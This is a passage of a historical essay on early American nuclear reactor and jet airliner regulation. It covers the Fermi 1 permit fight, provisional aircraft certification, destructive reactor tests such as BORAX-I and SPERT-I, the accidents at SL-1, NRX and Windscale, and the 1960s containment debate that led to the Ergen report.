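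Insurers had no accident record to work from either. They set provisional premiums based on each reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, charging $250,000 a year for Dresden and $130,000 for the Yankee plant in Massachusetts. They planned to recalculate the premiums after ten years and return much of the money if there had been no sizeable losses. The government's figure of $500 million had even less basis. The AEC at first opposed any fixed ceiling because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident, and Walker and Wellock call Anderson's choice of figure rather arbitrary. Representative Chet Holifield worried that government cover might encourage companies to build in riskier places.

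### The permit in court

On 31 August 1956 three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend PRDC's permit and hold a hearing. The unions supported nuclear power but wanted the government rather than private companies to lead its development, so safety was not their only motive. The AEC granted the hearing but refused the suspension.

The hearing ran from January to August 1957. Four members of the ACRS testified that research had moved forward but they stood by their letter. Hans Bethe, a physicist advising PRDC, described a safe way to look for instability. Operators would make the reactor's power swing slightly at a low level and study how the reactor responded. Bethe said that measurements at 50 to 100 megawatts of heat could reveal an instability that would appear only at 300 megawatts. Manson Benedict of the ACRS accepted the principle, but wanted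 the cause of EBR-I's behaviour found before anyone tried the test at Lagoona Beach.

During the hearing, the AEC announced a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research, consulting and training. Negotiations had begun before the dispute and the terms were standard, but the agency was now judging the safety of a project it was helping to pay for. The Joint Committee refused to authorise the money. The AEC did not uphold the permit until December 1958 or issue a final decision until May 1959, and construction continued throughout. The unions had warned that spending so much money on a reactor would create irresistible pressure to run it. In the final decision, the commissioners replied that PRDC had taken the financial risk with its "eyes wide open" and that talk of such pressure was "quite absurd".

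The unions then argued in the federal courts that the law required the same safety finding for a construction permit as for an operating licence. The AEC replied that Congress had deliberately distinguished the two, knowing that the technology was still developing. In June 1960 an appeals court ruled for the unions by two to one. It also held that the AEC needed compelling reasons to put a reactor near so many people.

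The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 12 June 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC could leave its definitive safety finding until the operating licence, since problems that then looked insoluble might be solved during construction. The Court did not consider whether the reactor was safe. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought a safety review after construction came too late. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

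### Fermi 1 and the power of money already spent

The AEC raised the power limit of PRDC's reactor, known as Fermi 1, in stages. When the chain reaction first started in August 1963, the licence allowed only 1 megawatt of heat. More than two years of low-power tests followed. EBR-II began generating electricity in 1964, so engineers had some experience with a larger breeder before the AEC raised Fermi 1's limit to 200 megawatts in December 1965.

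On 5 October 1966 the operators had raised the power to about 31 megawatts when radiation alarms sounded, and they shut the reactor down. A zirconium plate had come loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. Parts of two fuel assemblies melted. Nobody was hurt, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity outside the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

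The plate was part of a liner that the designers had added to protect the vessel from melted fuel. It came loose and caused the accident, after ten years in which the arguments over the reactor had been mostly about bowed fuel rods and melted cores. Brooks had worried about this kind of detail. Two years at 1 megawatt would probably not have exposed the problem, because a blocked channel produces little heat at half a percent of the later limit. But the gradual increase in power still helped. The reactor was running at about 15 percent of its limit when the fuel melted, so there was much less heat to remove than there would have been at 200 megawatts.

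PRDC had spent $8 million before it had a permit, and in 1957 it estimated that developing, building and testing the reactor would cost $43.2 million. The evidence is mixed on whether this spending made the AEC more willing to license the finished plant. Judge Warren Burger, dissenting in the appeals court, refused to believe that the agency would lower its standards to rescue investors, and the slow start-up of Fermi 1 is some evidence for his view. But no federal licensing board refused an operating licence outright until January 1984, when one rejected the nearly complete Byron plant in Illinois. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and Byron had a licence before the end of the year.

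This record does not prove that the later reviews were weak, because owners usually corrected faults until the regulator was satisfied. A bad plant was therefore more likely to be late than rejected. But correction worked only for what an owner could still change. After Fermi 1 was built, the AEC could limit its power, demand more tests or require new equipment, but it could not move the reactor away from Detroit. Some members of the ACRS had wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. The AEC thus decided where to build, which was the hardest decision to reverse, when it knew least about the reactor. The money already spent would have mattered even to a scrupulous regulator, because the only remedy for a bad site was to abandon the plant.

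For many later plants, the AEC split the second decision in two, with a provisional operating licence followed by a full-term one. Oyster Creek in New Jersey received its provisional licence in 1969 but did not receive its full-term licence until 1991.

### Jets that could fly but not carry passengers

By the middle of 1958 American airlines had ordered several hundred jet and turboprop airliners, at a cost of nearly $2 billion. They wanted to train crews and practise maintenance before the type certificates were issued. The existing experimental certificates were little use for this, since they mostly covered manufacturers' test flights. Regulation SR-425, set out in the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Provisional Certification and Operation of Multi-engine Turbine-Powered Transport Airplanes* (1958), created a provisional stage between experimental and type certification. It took effect on 20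 June, about four months before the Boeing 707 entered American airline service.

Only a manufacturer that already had a certified transport aircraft in approved production could apply. It had to have flown the new type for at least 100 hours and through every manoeuvre that the final certificate would require, and the government's flight-test programme had to be under way. The manufacturer also wrote a provisional flight manual. If it had not yet established one of the aircraft's limits, it had to impose a suitable restriction. Each aircraft had to fly for a further five hours and display the words "provisional airworthiness" beside every entrance in letters at least two inches high.

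An airline could then use the aircraft for crew training, service tests and simulated airline flights, but not to carry paying passengers, cargo or mail. Crews needed approved procedures for airports where they might take off or approach over populated areas. The provisional certificate lasted six months, a term the Board chose so that only aircraft close to full approval would qualify. Before carrying passengers, a jet still had to meet all the ordinary airworthiness rules and the special performance rules known as SR-422.

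The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, asked for more flying hours before certification, both for the type and for each aircraft. The Board conceded that more hours might be desirable but said, without giving a calculation, that the minimums were safe enough for the kind of flying it was allowing. By the rule of three, 100 hours without a serious failure show only that such failures happen less than about three times in every 100 hours, a rate far too high for an airline. The Board's answer was reasonable only because it had kept the public off the aircraft. It also refused the airlines' request to carry cargo and mail, but said they could apply again later if they could show that the flights would improve safety and not just earn money.

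The Board was less strict about flight recorders. Its safety staff had asked for comments on making them compulsory in provisionally certified aircraft. The industry replied that this would be extremely burdensome, and at least one large airline could not be sure of having recorders in time. The Board only urged companies to install them as soon as they could. Airlines still had to keep flight logs and inspection records and show them to the manufacturer and the government. But the main purpose of the provisional period was to gain experience, and a recorder would have captured things that a pilot's log missed.

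Later versions of the rule moved somewhat away from that purpose. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Provisional Certification and Operation of Aircraft*, issued in 1961, recounts that a revision of April 1960 had extended provisional certificates to piston-engined, private and executive aircraft and allowed sales demonstrations and market surveys. The revision also created two classes of certificate. Under the 1961 rule, a Class I certificate, for the manufacturer's own use, required 50 hours of flying and lasted up to 24 months. Class II, which airlines could use, kept the 100 hours and the six-month limit. The 1961 rule also let some engine makers apply for Class I certificates, partly on the ground that selling engines would promote civil aviation. Provisional certificates were still in use in 2006, when the AIN trade-press article *Provisional certification* listed demonstration flights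 and market surveys among their uses.

Six months of training flights could show whether pilots misjudged landings, whether mechanics could reach a part, and how much fuel a jet burned while waiting to land. But six months was far too short to reveal metal fatigue, which might take thousands of flights to appear. Reviewers had even less evidence when they issued a reactor's construction permit. The reactor did not yet exist, so they had only calculations, laboratory results and the behaviour of other machines. Running the finished reactor at low power then tested the physics of the core, but cooling faults might not appear until it was producing a lot of heat. By then it held dangerous fission products, and the neighbours were already at risk.

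Aviation regulators could also withdraw approval more easily. If the manufacturer or the government decided that a jet needed a change to be safe, the airline had to ground it until the change was made. A provisional certificate expired unless the government acted, whereas PRDC's permit stayed in force through nearly five years of litigation because nobody suspended it. Aircraft makers also had a lot of money at stake, since they normally began production before certification was complete, but a finished aircraft could go back to the factory for changes. When a type certificate was issued early, the Board let the provisional one run for up to 60 more days so that airlines could return their aircraft for any modifications the tests had shown to be necessary.

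## Reactors destroyed on purpose and the first real accidents

Reviewers could judge a reactor on paper only if someone had measured how reactors behave when they fail, and normal operation doesn't produce those measurements. American laboratories therefore wrecked several small reactors in the desert between 1954 and 1966. *Description of the Kiwi-TNT Excursion and Related Experiments* (King, Ackworth and colleagues, 1966) lists what government agencies eventually ask about an accident in any reactor that could endanger the public: how much energy it would release, how violent the explosion would be, which fission products would escape, and where they would go. Engineers also wanted to know whether a power surge would stop by itself.

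The AEC could test reactors at a site in the Idaho desert, which it chose in 1949. According to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, the Reactor Safeguard Committee had advised the agency to keep experimental reactors away from its existing laboratories. Walter Zinn, the director of Argonne National Laboratory, agreed, writing that for a country with so much land and money, "a very conservative attitude on safety is not an unnecessary luxury".

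### How a power surge starts and stops

In a reactor at steady power, each fission causes on average exactly one more. Pulling out a control rod raises this average, and engineers call the excess the reactivity, ρ. Most new neutrons fly out the instant a nucleus splits, but a fraction β, about 0.7 percent, come from fission products seconds later. As long as ρ is smaller than β, the chain reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough to control. If ρ is larger than β, the reaction grows without waiting for them. The power then multiplies by 2.7 in every period T, which is roughly

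T = ℓ ÷ (ρ − β)

where ℓ is the average time between one fission and the next.

*Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* (Dietrich, 1955) gives the figures for BORAX-I, the first reactor that Argonne destroyed. Its prompt neutron lifetime, ℓ, was about 0.000065 seconds. Subtracting the delayed neutron fraction of 0.007 from a reactivity of 3.26 percent leaves 0.0256, which gives a period of 0.000065 ÷ 0.0256, or about 2.5 milliseconds. The instruments recorded 2.6. At that rate the power grows tenfold every 6 milliseconds and would go from one watt to ten billion watts in 60 milliseconds, while the control rods took about a second to drive in.

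Water can stop the surge much sooner. In most water-cooled reactors the water also slows the neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium far more readily than fast ones. When the fuel heats up, the water beside it boils and the steam pushes other water out of the core. More neutrons then stay fast or escape, and the chain reaction dies away. Dietrich put the effect in BORAX-I at 0.27 percentage points of reactivity for each 1 percent of the core's water that steam replaced. Replacing about an eighth of the water with steam would therefore cancel the whole 3.26 percent.

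The weak point is the delay before steam forms, because heat must first reach the surface of the fuel. In surges with a period of 15 to 20 milliseconds, the middle of a BORAX fuel plate was only a few percent hotter than its surface. Argonne calculated that in a surge with a period of 2.6 milliseconds, the middle was more than twice as hot as the surface. The metal could then melt before enough steam had formed.

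### BORAX-I, 1954

Argonne had built BORAX-I in 1953 to find out whether a reactor could run steadily with its water boiling. The core was a stack of thin aluminium plates containing uranium, in a tank four feet across and open to the sky. The crew worked from a trailer half a mile away. Many times during 1953, they used springs to fire the central control rod down out of the core, adding more reactivity at each step. Steam stopped every power surge. The sharpest surge, with a period of 5 milliseconds, threw water 30 feet into the air and bent the fuel plates.

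By 1954 Argonne was ready to replace the reactor, and Zinn asked the AEC to let him destroy it. According to Idaho National Laboratory, he told headquarters that the worst imaginable outcome was losing the use of the site for a few weeks while crews cleaned it. He argued that until scientists measured accidents, nuclear hazards would remain a matter of speculation. The ACRS agreed that the test was worthwhile.

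Dietrich's colleagues aimed for a power surge that would just begin to melt the fuel. Working from very few earlier cold-water results, they predicted a release of 80 megawatt-seconds and melting in about 4 percent of the fuel plates. On 21 July the test was put off because the wind was wrong, and the official guests went home disappointed. Some of the team talked of using dynamite to put on a display in case the reactor test was unimpressive.

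The crew fired the rod at 8:20 the next morning. The surge released about 135 megawatt-seconds, nearly 70 percent more than predicted, and melted most of the core. That energy equals 37.5 kilowatt-hours, less than many houses use in two days, but the reactor produced it in a few hundredths of a second. The pressure probably passed 10,000 pounds per square inch, though nobody expected the tank to survive much more than 1,000. It burst the tank and threw the 2,200-pound control-rod mechanism about 30 feet into the air. A Navy explosives expert calculated that 6 to 17 pounds of TNT would have done similar damage.

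Fuel fragments landed 200 to 300 feet away, and surveys gave no sign that a large share of the fission products had gone further. Radiation at the trailer briefly exceeded 400 milliroentgens an hour and fell below 1 within five minutes. The crew had waited for a wind that blew towards empty desert, but about two hours later the wind roughly reversed. A monitoring station at the site's central buildings then recorded five times its normal background radiation.

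Dietrich blamed the low prediction on the uncertainty of extrapolating from milder surges. An AEC list of accidental chain reactions, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, includes BORAX-I and gives the cause as "Estimate of expected excursion too low". The test did not settle whether hot aluminium had reacted with the water and added to the blast. Zinn also underestimated the clean-up. Contamination made it impractical to keep working there, so Argonne built BORAX-II about 200 yards away. The AEC buried the wreck where it lay, and crews had to cover the burial ground with a rock barrier in the 1990s.

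### The same accident without a plan: SL-1

SL-1 was a small Army power reactor at the Idaho station, a prototype for reactors that would power remote radar bases. Argonne had designed it, and it too had aluminium-clad fuel plates in water. On the night of 3 January 1961, three servicemen were reconnecting its control rods after a holiday shutdown. The job required lifting the central rod about four inches by hand. One of them pulled it out about 20 inches, and investigators never established why.

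The power surged with a period of roughly four milliseconds. Steam drove the water above the core up against the lid, and the vessel jumped about nine feet. All three men died, the first people killed by an American reactor accident. McCullough and colleagues had warned in 1955 that luck had helped prevent such accidents.

Radiation limited investigators to very short visits to the building, so they had to reconstruct much of the accident from fragments and samples. Earlier tests helped a great deal. BORAX-I had shown that ejecting one central rod from a core of this type could melt the fuel and burst the tank. BORAX and a second series of Idaho experiments, SPERT, had also shown how the energy of a surge rises as its period shortens. General Electric's engineers, who took the wreck apart for the AEC, modelled how steam and expanding plates shut down such a reactor, which let them check whether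 a 20-inch rod withdrawal would account for the damage. They estimated that the surge released about 130 megawatt-seconds, almost the same as in BORAX-I.

The resemblance also weakens the case that the tests prevented accidents. Argonne had blown up a reactor by ejecting its central rod, yet it went on to design SL-1, in which the central rod alone could start a violent surge. The laboratory had learned from BORAX that boiling limits a surge, and was perhaps more reassured by this than the final test justified. After SL-1, American designers adopted the rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully withdrawn.

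### SPERT-I and an explosion that nobody could extrapolate

The SL-1 surge had a period in a range that no one had tested. Surges with periods longer than about 8 milliseconds had at most bent fuel plates slightly, while a surge with a period of 2.6 milliseconds had blown BORAX-I apart. *Report of the Spert I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964) describes how Phillips Petroleum, which ran SPERT for the AEC, tested progressively shorter periods in this range in 1962, using another reactor with a core of aluminium plates in an open tank.

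Tests at 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds melted up to about 3 percent of the core and fused some plates together. The pressures fit the trend from milder surges. The team extended that trend to the next test and predicted no destructive pressure, although they recognised that melting fuel or a chemical reaction might produce new effects.

On 5 November they ran a surge with a period of 3.2 milliseconds. It released 31 megawatt-seconds and shut itself down as predicted. About 15 milliseconds after the power peaked, when the surge was nearly over, a pressure pulse destroyed the core. Miller and colleagues concluded that melting plates had probably trapped a little water, which flashed into steam and scattered molten metal into the rest of the water. The fragments then made more steam very quickly. A reaction between aluminium and water added about 4 megawatt-seconds, but probably only after the first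 explosion had broken up the fuel.

Miller and colleagues wrote that the explosion had been "qualitatively absent in all previous tests" and was in that sense unpredictable. This is a more serious failure than the low estimate for BORAX-I. A margin of a factor of two or three would have covered BORAX-I's extra energy, but no margin on the pressure trend would have revealed that a different process was about to begin. Miller and colleagues suggested that BORAX-I might have exploded in the same way, after steam had already stopped the surge.

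The SPERT team next turned to uranium oxide, the fuel in most power reactors. The *Spert I Low-Enrichment Oxide Core Destructive Tests Program Safety Analysis Report* covered surges with periods as short as 1.8 milliseconds. The oxide core survived its tests with a few burst fuel rods. Most of the uranium in such fuel is uranium-238, which absorbs more neutrons as soon as it gets hot, so the surge starts to weaken before any steam forms. In 1974 the AEC drew on SPERT-programme tests to limit the heat that a control-rod accident could put into each gram of oxide fuel.

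### Reactors meant for space

The government planned to launch reactors on rockets, and a rocket might drop one into the sea. Water around a small reactor reflects escaping neutrons back into it, which can start a power surge. On 1 April 1964, engineers in Idaho simulated such an accident in a test called SNAPTRAN-3, using a version of the SNAP-10A satellite reactor. They submerged it in a tank and used an explosive charge to pull away the sleeve that was suppressing the chain reaction. The surge released about 32 megawatt-seconds, close to what their models gave, and hydrogen escaping from the hot fuel broke the reactor apart. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the test showed that the reactor would destroy itself at once rather than keep running and building up fission products. In 1966 another test, SNAPTRAN-2, destroyed a similar reactor in open air.

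In *Radiological Consequences of BORAX/SPERT/SNAPTRAN Experiments*, Smith (1981) reviewed where the radioactivity had gone. When fuel broke up under water, essentially all the radioactive iodine stayed in the water. At SPERT-I, Miller and colleagues had estimated that less than 0.7 percent of all the fission products and less than 0.01 percent of the iodine reached the atmosphere. The AEC's 1962 siting calculation assumed that half the core's iodine escaped into the containment building, so the tests suggested that the regulators had been very cautious on this point.

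KIWI-TNT was a much larger explosion and involved no water. Los Alamos was developing a nuclear rocket engine with a graphite core that ran at more than 2,000°C. Its scientists could not predict a runaway well because, King and colleagues explain, nobody knew how graphite behaves when it vaporises in a runaway, and no laboratory could reproduce the conditions. The engineers modified the control drums of a nearly standard engine reactor to turn about 100 times faster than normal. They set the reactor off at Jackass Flats, Nevada, on 12 January 1965.

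*Environmental Effects of the Kiwi-TNT Effluent* (Fultyn, 1968) compares the test results with the forecasts. The best estimate a few months before the test was 900 billion billion fissions, but the test produced 310 billion billion. A revised forecast that about 36 percent of the core would vaporise was also too high, as only 5 to 20 percent did. The forecast that three-quarters of the fission products would escape was much closer, as about two-thirds did. The test released roughly 10,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, about 75 times as much as BORAX-I. A 98-pound piece of the pressure vessel landed more than 1,500 feet away. The pressure gauges inside the core gave no usable readings.

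Fultyn estimated that radiation would probably have killed anyone within about 300 feet. Aircraft followed the cloud across Death Valley and over the Los Angeles area to the Pacific, and air samplers as far as San Diego picked up traces. The highest dose measured outside the test range was 5.7 milliroentgens, less than a four-thousandth of the 25 rem in the siting rule. Monitors found no fresh fission products in 74 milk samples, though nearly all the cows were eating baled hay rather than grass the cloud had passed over. The dose was small, but the laboratory had knowingly sent radioactive debris over a large city to get its data.

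### Accidents that nobody had staged

In Canada's NRX research reactor, at Chalk River in Ontario, steam could make a surge worse instead of stopping it. The reactor used heavy water to slow its neutrons and ordinary water to cool its fuel. Ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, so when it boiled away in the cooling channels, the chain reaction sped up. On 12 December 1952, during a low-power experiment with reduced cooling, an operator in the basement opened the wrong valves and raised several shut-off rods. The supervisor went down to correct this, then gave the control room a wrong button number over the telephone, which led to more rods being raised. When the operators tried to shut down the reactor, some of the rods failed to drop. The power rose to at least twice the normal maximum before the operators stopped it by draining the heavy water. Fuel melted, about a million gallons of contaminated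 water collected in the basement, and the reactor was out of service for 14 months.

In EBR-I, the small breeder whose core partly melted in 1955, the chain reaction had also sped up as the core got hotter. The accidents at NRX and EBR-I showed that whether a power surge limits itself depends on the reactor's design. An engineer who knew only the BORAX results might have concluded that every surge limits itself.

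In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire without a power surge of this kind. It was one of two there that made plutonium for Britain's bombs. Fans blew air through the graphite core and out of a chimney, so there was no sealed building to contain a release. Neutrons knock graphite's atoms out of place, which stores energy in it, and the operators periodically heated the core to release this energy. The fuel caught fire during one of these heatings. The thermometers were placed for normal running and missed the hottest part of the core. The fire burned for about three days before water and a cut in the air supply put it out. Roughly 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, and the authorities banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. By comparison, about 80 curies of iodine-131 escaped from SL-1, a smaller reactor with water in its vessel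 and an ordinary steel building around it.

Reactors therefore had some accident record when regulators began licensing them. By the end of 1956, the United States alone had built 90 reactors, according to the *Twenty-first Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1957). But only four of the 73 still operating or licensed were civilian power reactors, and all four were experiments. Most of the rest were for research, testing, plutonium production or military use. Regulators could use accidents at these reactors to identify some of the ways reactors fail, but not to estimate how often a commercial power station would fail.

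All four accidents began during non-routine work: experiments at NRX and EBR-I, a heating procedure at Windscale, and maintenance at SL-1. Human mistakes or misjudgments contributed to each.

### What the destroyed reactors could not show

The test reactors held very few fission products. The number of fissions implies that the surge in BORAX-I made about 2 milligrams of them and the one in KIWI-TNT about an eighth of a gram. McCullough's example power plant made 100 kilograms in a year. Gram for gram, fresh fission products are much more radioactive than old ones, but most of their radioactivity disappears within hours. Fultyn specified that a surge like KIWI-TNT's would be harmless beyond about two miles only if the reactor had not been running beforehand.

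A commercial plant such as Fermi 1 was too expensive to destroy in a test. BORAX-I was a worn-out experimental reactor in a hole in the ground, and Argonne salvaged its control-rod mechanism for the next reactor. Engineers therefore had to scale up from results on small cores, although they had already seen a new process appear between one test and the next.

A more basic limitation was that these experiments were all about surges. They gave good evidence that water-cooled cores of certain designs would shut down a fast surge without help, and the oxide tests extended this to power-station fuel. But a reactor that has shut itself down still needs cooling. By McCullough's formula for leftover heat, a 3,000-megawatt (thermal) power reactor still produces 210 megawatts one second after shutdown, so it gives off more heat in that second than BORAX-I did in its entire surge. Fultyn noted in 1968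 that surges had been the main worry when Los Alamos planned KIWI-TNT, and that attention had since moved to the loss-of-coolant accident. The AEC's main experiments on that accident, semiscale and LOFT, had yet to produce their results.

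## Reactors ordered at sizes no one had operated

While the AEC was still planning its loss-of-coolant experiments, utilities began ordering reactors several times larger than any in operation. At the end of 1962, the two largest American nuclear plants were Dresden, at 202 megawatts of electricity, and Indian Point, which got 163 megawatts from its reactor and 112 from an oil-fired heater. By the end of 1966, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, had ordered two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each.

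*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) shows that reactor orders ran far ahead of operating experience. Jersey Central Power and Light ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in 1963, and it began commercial operation in 1969. In those six years, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. American companies ordered seven reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity ordered. Philip Sporn, a former president of one of the country's largest power companies, called this surge in orders the "great bandwagon market".

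### Fixed prices and bigger plants

General Electric started the boom by selling a plant at a loss. It had not sold a reactor since 1961, so it offered Jersey Central a "turnkey" contract to build all of Oyster Creek, obtain the permits and hand over a working plant for $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt. Jersey Central calculated that the plant's power would be cheaper than power from a coal plant on the same site or beside a mine in Pennsylvania.

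Sporn told Congress's Joint Committee that General Electric's price was no great breakthrough. He argued that it reflected a bidding war with Westinghouse and that General Electric had arrived at it by extrapolation, because nobody had built such a plant. The two companies sold twelve turnkey plants in three years, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and in June 1966 went back to selling only the reactor and its steam equipment. Buyers could not tell from General Electric's fixed price what a plant cost to build, and later buyers had to carry much more of the risk of cost overruns.

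The other attraction was economy of scale. One 1,000-megawatt plant needs one site, one set of foundations and one control room, while five 200-megawatt plants need five of each. These savings mattered more for nuclear power than for coal because reactors were expensive to build and cheap to fuel. Neighbouring power companies were also linking their networks, so the owner of a very large plant could sell whatever power its own customers didn't use.

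### Design by extrapolation

Manufacturers called their method "design by extrapolation". They took a plant that worked, enlarged its parts by calculation and sold the larger version before seeing how intermediate sizes ran. General Electric and Westinghouse had done this with coal and oil plants since the early 1950s, apparently with success. They designed with the help of computers, used stronger materials and built large margins for error into their calculations.

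They also had a fair argument that waiting would take too long. Electricity use was growing by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it in a decade. If the industry had gone from 200 megawatts to 500, then 800, then 1,100, and waited each time for the new size to start up, the three steps would have taken 18 years at Oyster Creek's pace of six years per plant. That doesn't include any time to study the results. Demand would have more than tripled by then.

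By the late 1960s, though, the method was working less well even for coal. Walker quotes a utility executive who had hoped his huge new coal stations would run like the old ones: "They sure as hell don't." The Joint Committee, which strongly favoured nuclear power, worried that reactor makers were taking a much bigger step in size than anyone had with conventional plants.

These disappointments were mainly economic. A station that keeps breaking down loses money, but a reactor shut down because of a faulty turbine may endanger nobody. The cost evidence doesn't show that large reactors were more dangerous than small ones either. In 1973, according to AEC figures in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, a nuclear plant took about 7.5 years to build and a comparable coal or oil plant about six, so nuclear projects were exposed to rising costs for longer.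 The turnkey losses are even weaker evidence, because General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek from the start. The evidence that large reactors were more dangerous came from the physics of the core.

### The first doubts about containment

By the early 1960s, reactor safety depended heavily on the containment building. In December 1962, Consolidated Edison applied to build a 1,000-megawatt plant in Queens, in the middle of New York City, where about five million people lived or worked within five miles. The company would have controlled an area of 675 by 550 feet around the plant. Its chairman said that experience at Indian Point had convinced him a reactor could safely go there, "or in Times Square for that matter". Local opposition helped stop the project, and the AEC informally kept reactors out of city centres but continued to consider suburban sites.

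In 1965, Commonwealth Edison applied to build a second reactor at Dresden, rated at 715 megawatts, and the ACRS questioned for the first time whether containment would always hold. The committee was worried about a rupture of the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core. Engineers had treated a complete rupture as not credible and had designed nothing to cope with one. David Okrent, a physicist on the committee, pressed General Electric on what would happen in a rupture. A company representative said that the containment could withstand a partial break in the vessel but not a complete one.

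The ACRS approved the reactor, then wrote to the AEC in November 1965. It called the chance of such a rupture very low but wanted designs that could survive one and better inspection of vessels. Manufacturers were annoyed. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made vessels, believed the possibility of massive failure had been "reduced to zero". The AEC nevertheless issued detailed guidelines on making and inspecting vessels in 1967, and the engineering society responsible for the industry's code eventually adopted many of them. By mid-1968 the ACRS saw substantial progress on vessel quality but much less on designs that could survive a rupture.

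### How a melted core could get out

A second threat to containment came directly from the increase in size. The heat that fuel gives off after shutdown rises in proportion to the reactor's power. By McCullough's formula, the first Dresden reactor, which ran at 630 megawatts of heat, would still produce about 9 megawatts of heat one hour after shutdown. A reactor running at 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would still produce 41 megawatts of heat at that point.

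The containment buildings did not grow in proportion to the reactors. A larger building can absorb more heat and steam before the pressure inside gets too high, so its volume is part of the safety margin. If a new plant produced 4.8 times as much leftover heat as an old one, in a building with 1.5 times the volume, each cubic metre would have to absorb about three times as much heat.

A larger mass of melted fuel is also harder to cool. Heat is produced throughout the mass but can leave only through its surface, and surface area grows more slowly than volume. A melted core with 4.8 times the volume of another of the same shape has only 2.8 times the surface area, so each square metre must carry away about 1.7 times as much heat.

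Experts were confident that a small plant's containment would hold even if the fuel melted through the pressure vessel. They came to think that in a large plant the fuel might also melt through the concrete floor and into the ground, which engineers called the "China syndrome". Melted fuel might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or release chemically explosive substances.

This undermined defence in depth, because a single event could now defeat two layers. As a hypothetical example, if a core melts once in 10,000 reactor-years and the containment independently fails one time in 100, a large release happens once in a million reactor-years. If the melting itself breaks the containment, a large release happens once in 10,000 reactor-years. The 1962 siting rule had the same weakness, because it assumed that the containment would stay intact.

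Extrapolation was poorly suited to finding this problem. Designers could enlarge every pump and pipe with a generous margin and still miss the size at which a melted core could breach the building around it. The explosion at SPERT-I had surprised the reactor's engineers in a similar way.

### The letter that the ACRS did not send

In June 1966, the ACRS was reviewing a third Dresden reactor. It was a copy of the second, which the AEC had already approved, and one ACRS member had expected "a very easy time". But when the committee asked what would happen if the core melted, neither Commonwealth Edison nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer. The committee delayed its decisions on that reactor and on Indian Point's second reactor, which at 916 megawatts would be about three times the size of the existing plant there.

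General Electric could not offer a way to contain a melted core if emergency cooling failed, so it added another system for flooding the core with water to make melting less likely. Westinghouse, which was supplying the Indian Point reactor, proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel to catch and solidify the fuel, but did not present it as a proven safeguard. Both companies relied on emergency cooling to prevent the core from melting.

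The ACRS decided to approve the two reactors with improved cooling and also to send the AEC a strong letter. An August 1966 draft of the letter called for more reliable emergency cooling and for reactors that could withstand a core melt if that cooling failed, with both to be well developed within two years. The committee considered existing designs good enough for remote sites, but thought the public needed more protection if reactors were to be built nearer to cities.

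The commissioners saw the draft and asked the committee not to send it. They thought such an accident very unlikely and feared the public would misunderstand the letter at a time when some people already opposed the new Indian Point reactor. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, offered a task force to study the problem instead. Some committee members protested that their approval of the reactors had depended on the letter, but the committee gave way. In October it sent a milder letter that ranked core melting and emergency cooling first among research needs.

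The commissioners' reasons were partly technical, since their staff also believed that preventing a melt was more promising than containing one. But the ACRS was the AEC's main source of independent advice, and the 1957 law made public only its reports on licence applications, so the AEC could keep a general warning private.

### The Ergen report

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from national laboratories and AEC-funded research institutions. Ergen warned the ACRS in December 1966 that this membership might make the report too optimistic. He and a minority of the others thought that many of the report's conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact" and considered dissenting, but decided not to after the majority agreed to some changes. The report took a year, though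 the AEC had asked for it in about two months.

The Ergen report, published in October 1967, contained the first official public admission that a loss-of-coolant accident could lead to a breach of containment. It considered the sudden and complete break of the largest pipe carrying water to the core. If emergency cooling then failed and much of the core melted, nobody knew enough to be certain that existing containments would survive. The fuel would probably get through them within a few hours to a few days. The worst release in an unpublished AEC study of 1964–65 had depended on an open door in the containment, but the breach described in the Ergen report did not.

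The task force still regarded the containment as a substantial safeguard but could no longer count on it as an independent last barrier, so safety now depended mostly on emergency cooling. From small laboratory experiments, the task force concluded that "sufficient reliance" could be placed on existing cooling systems. It also asked manufacturers to build the cooling circuit's pipes, pumps and valves to standards as high as those for the pressure vessel, because poor design and faulty welds had already caused small leaks in working plants. It recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that might survive a melted core, which had been the ACRS's main concern.

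The AEC's regulatory staff thought the report was too confident about emergency cooling and that the existing test data were inadequate. In February 1968, the ACRS complained to Seaborg that the report contained so little about new designs. The AEC published the report, but with a press release that left out the findings. It also withdrew the document number, which made copies harder to obtain.

From then on, the AEC's safety work focused mainly on preventing a core melt. This was sensible, since no one had a proven way to contain one, though it made safety depend much more on calculation. Engineers could at least measure a finished containment's leak rate, but they had no comparable test for emergency cooling in a full-sized plant.

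### Too many applications

The same few hundred people had to deal with these questions and with many new orders. Walker and Wellock report that between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, so the staff available for each case fell by nearly four-fifths. In 1969 Seaborg appealed to President Nixon for money to hire more people, with little success.

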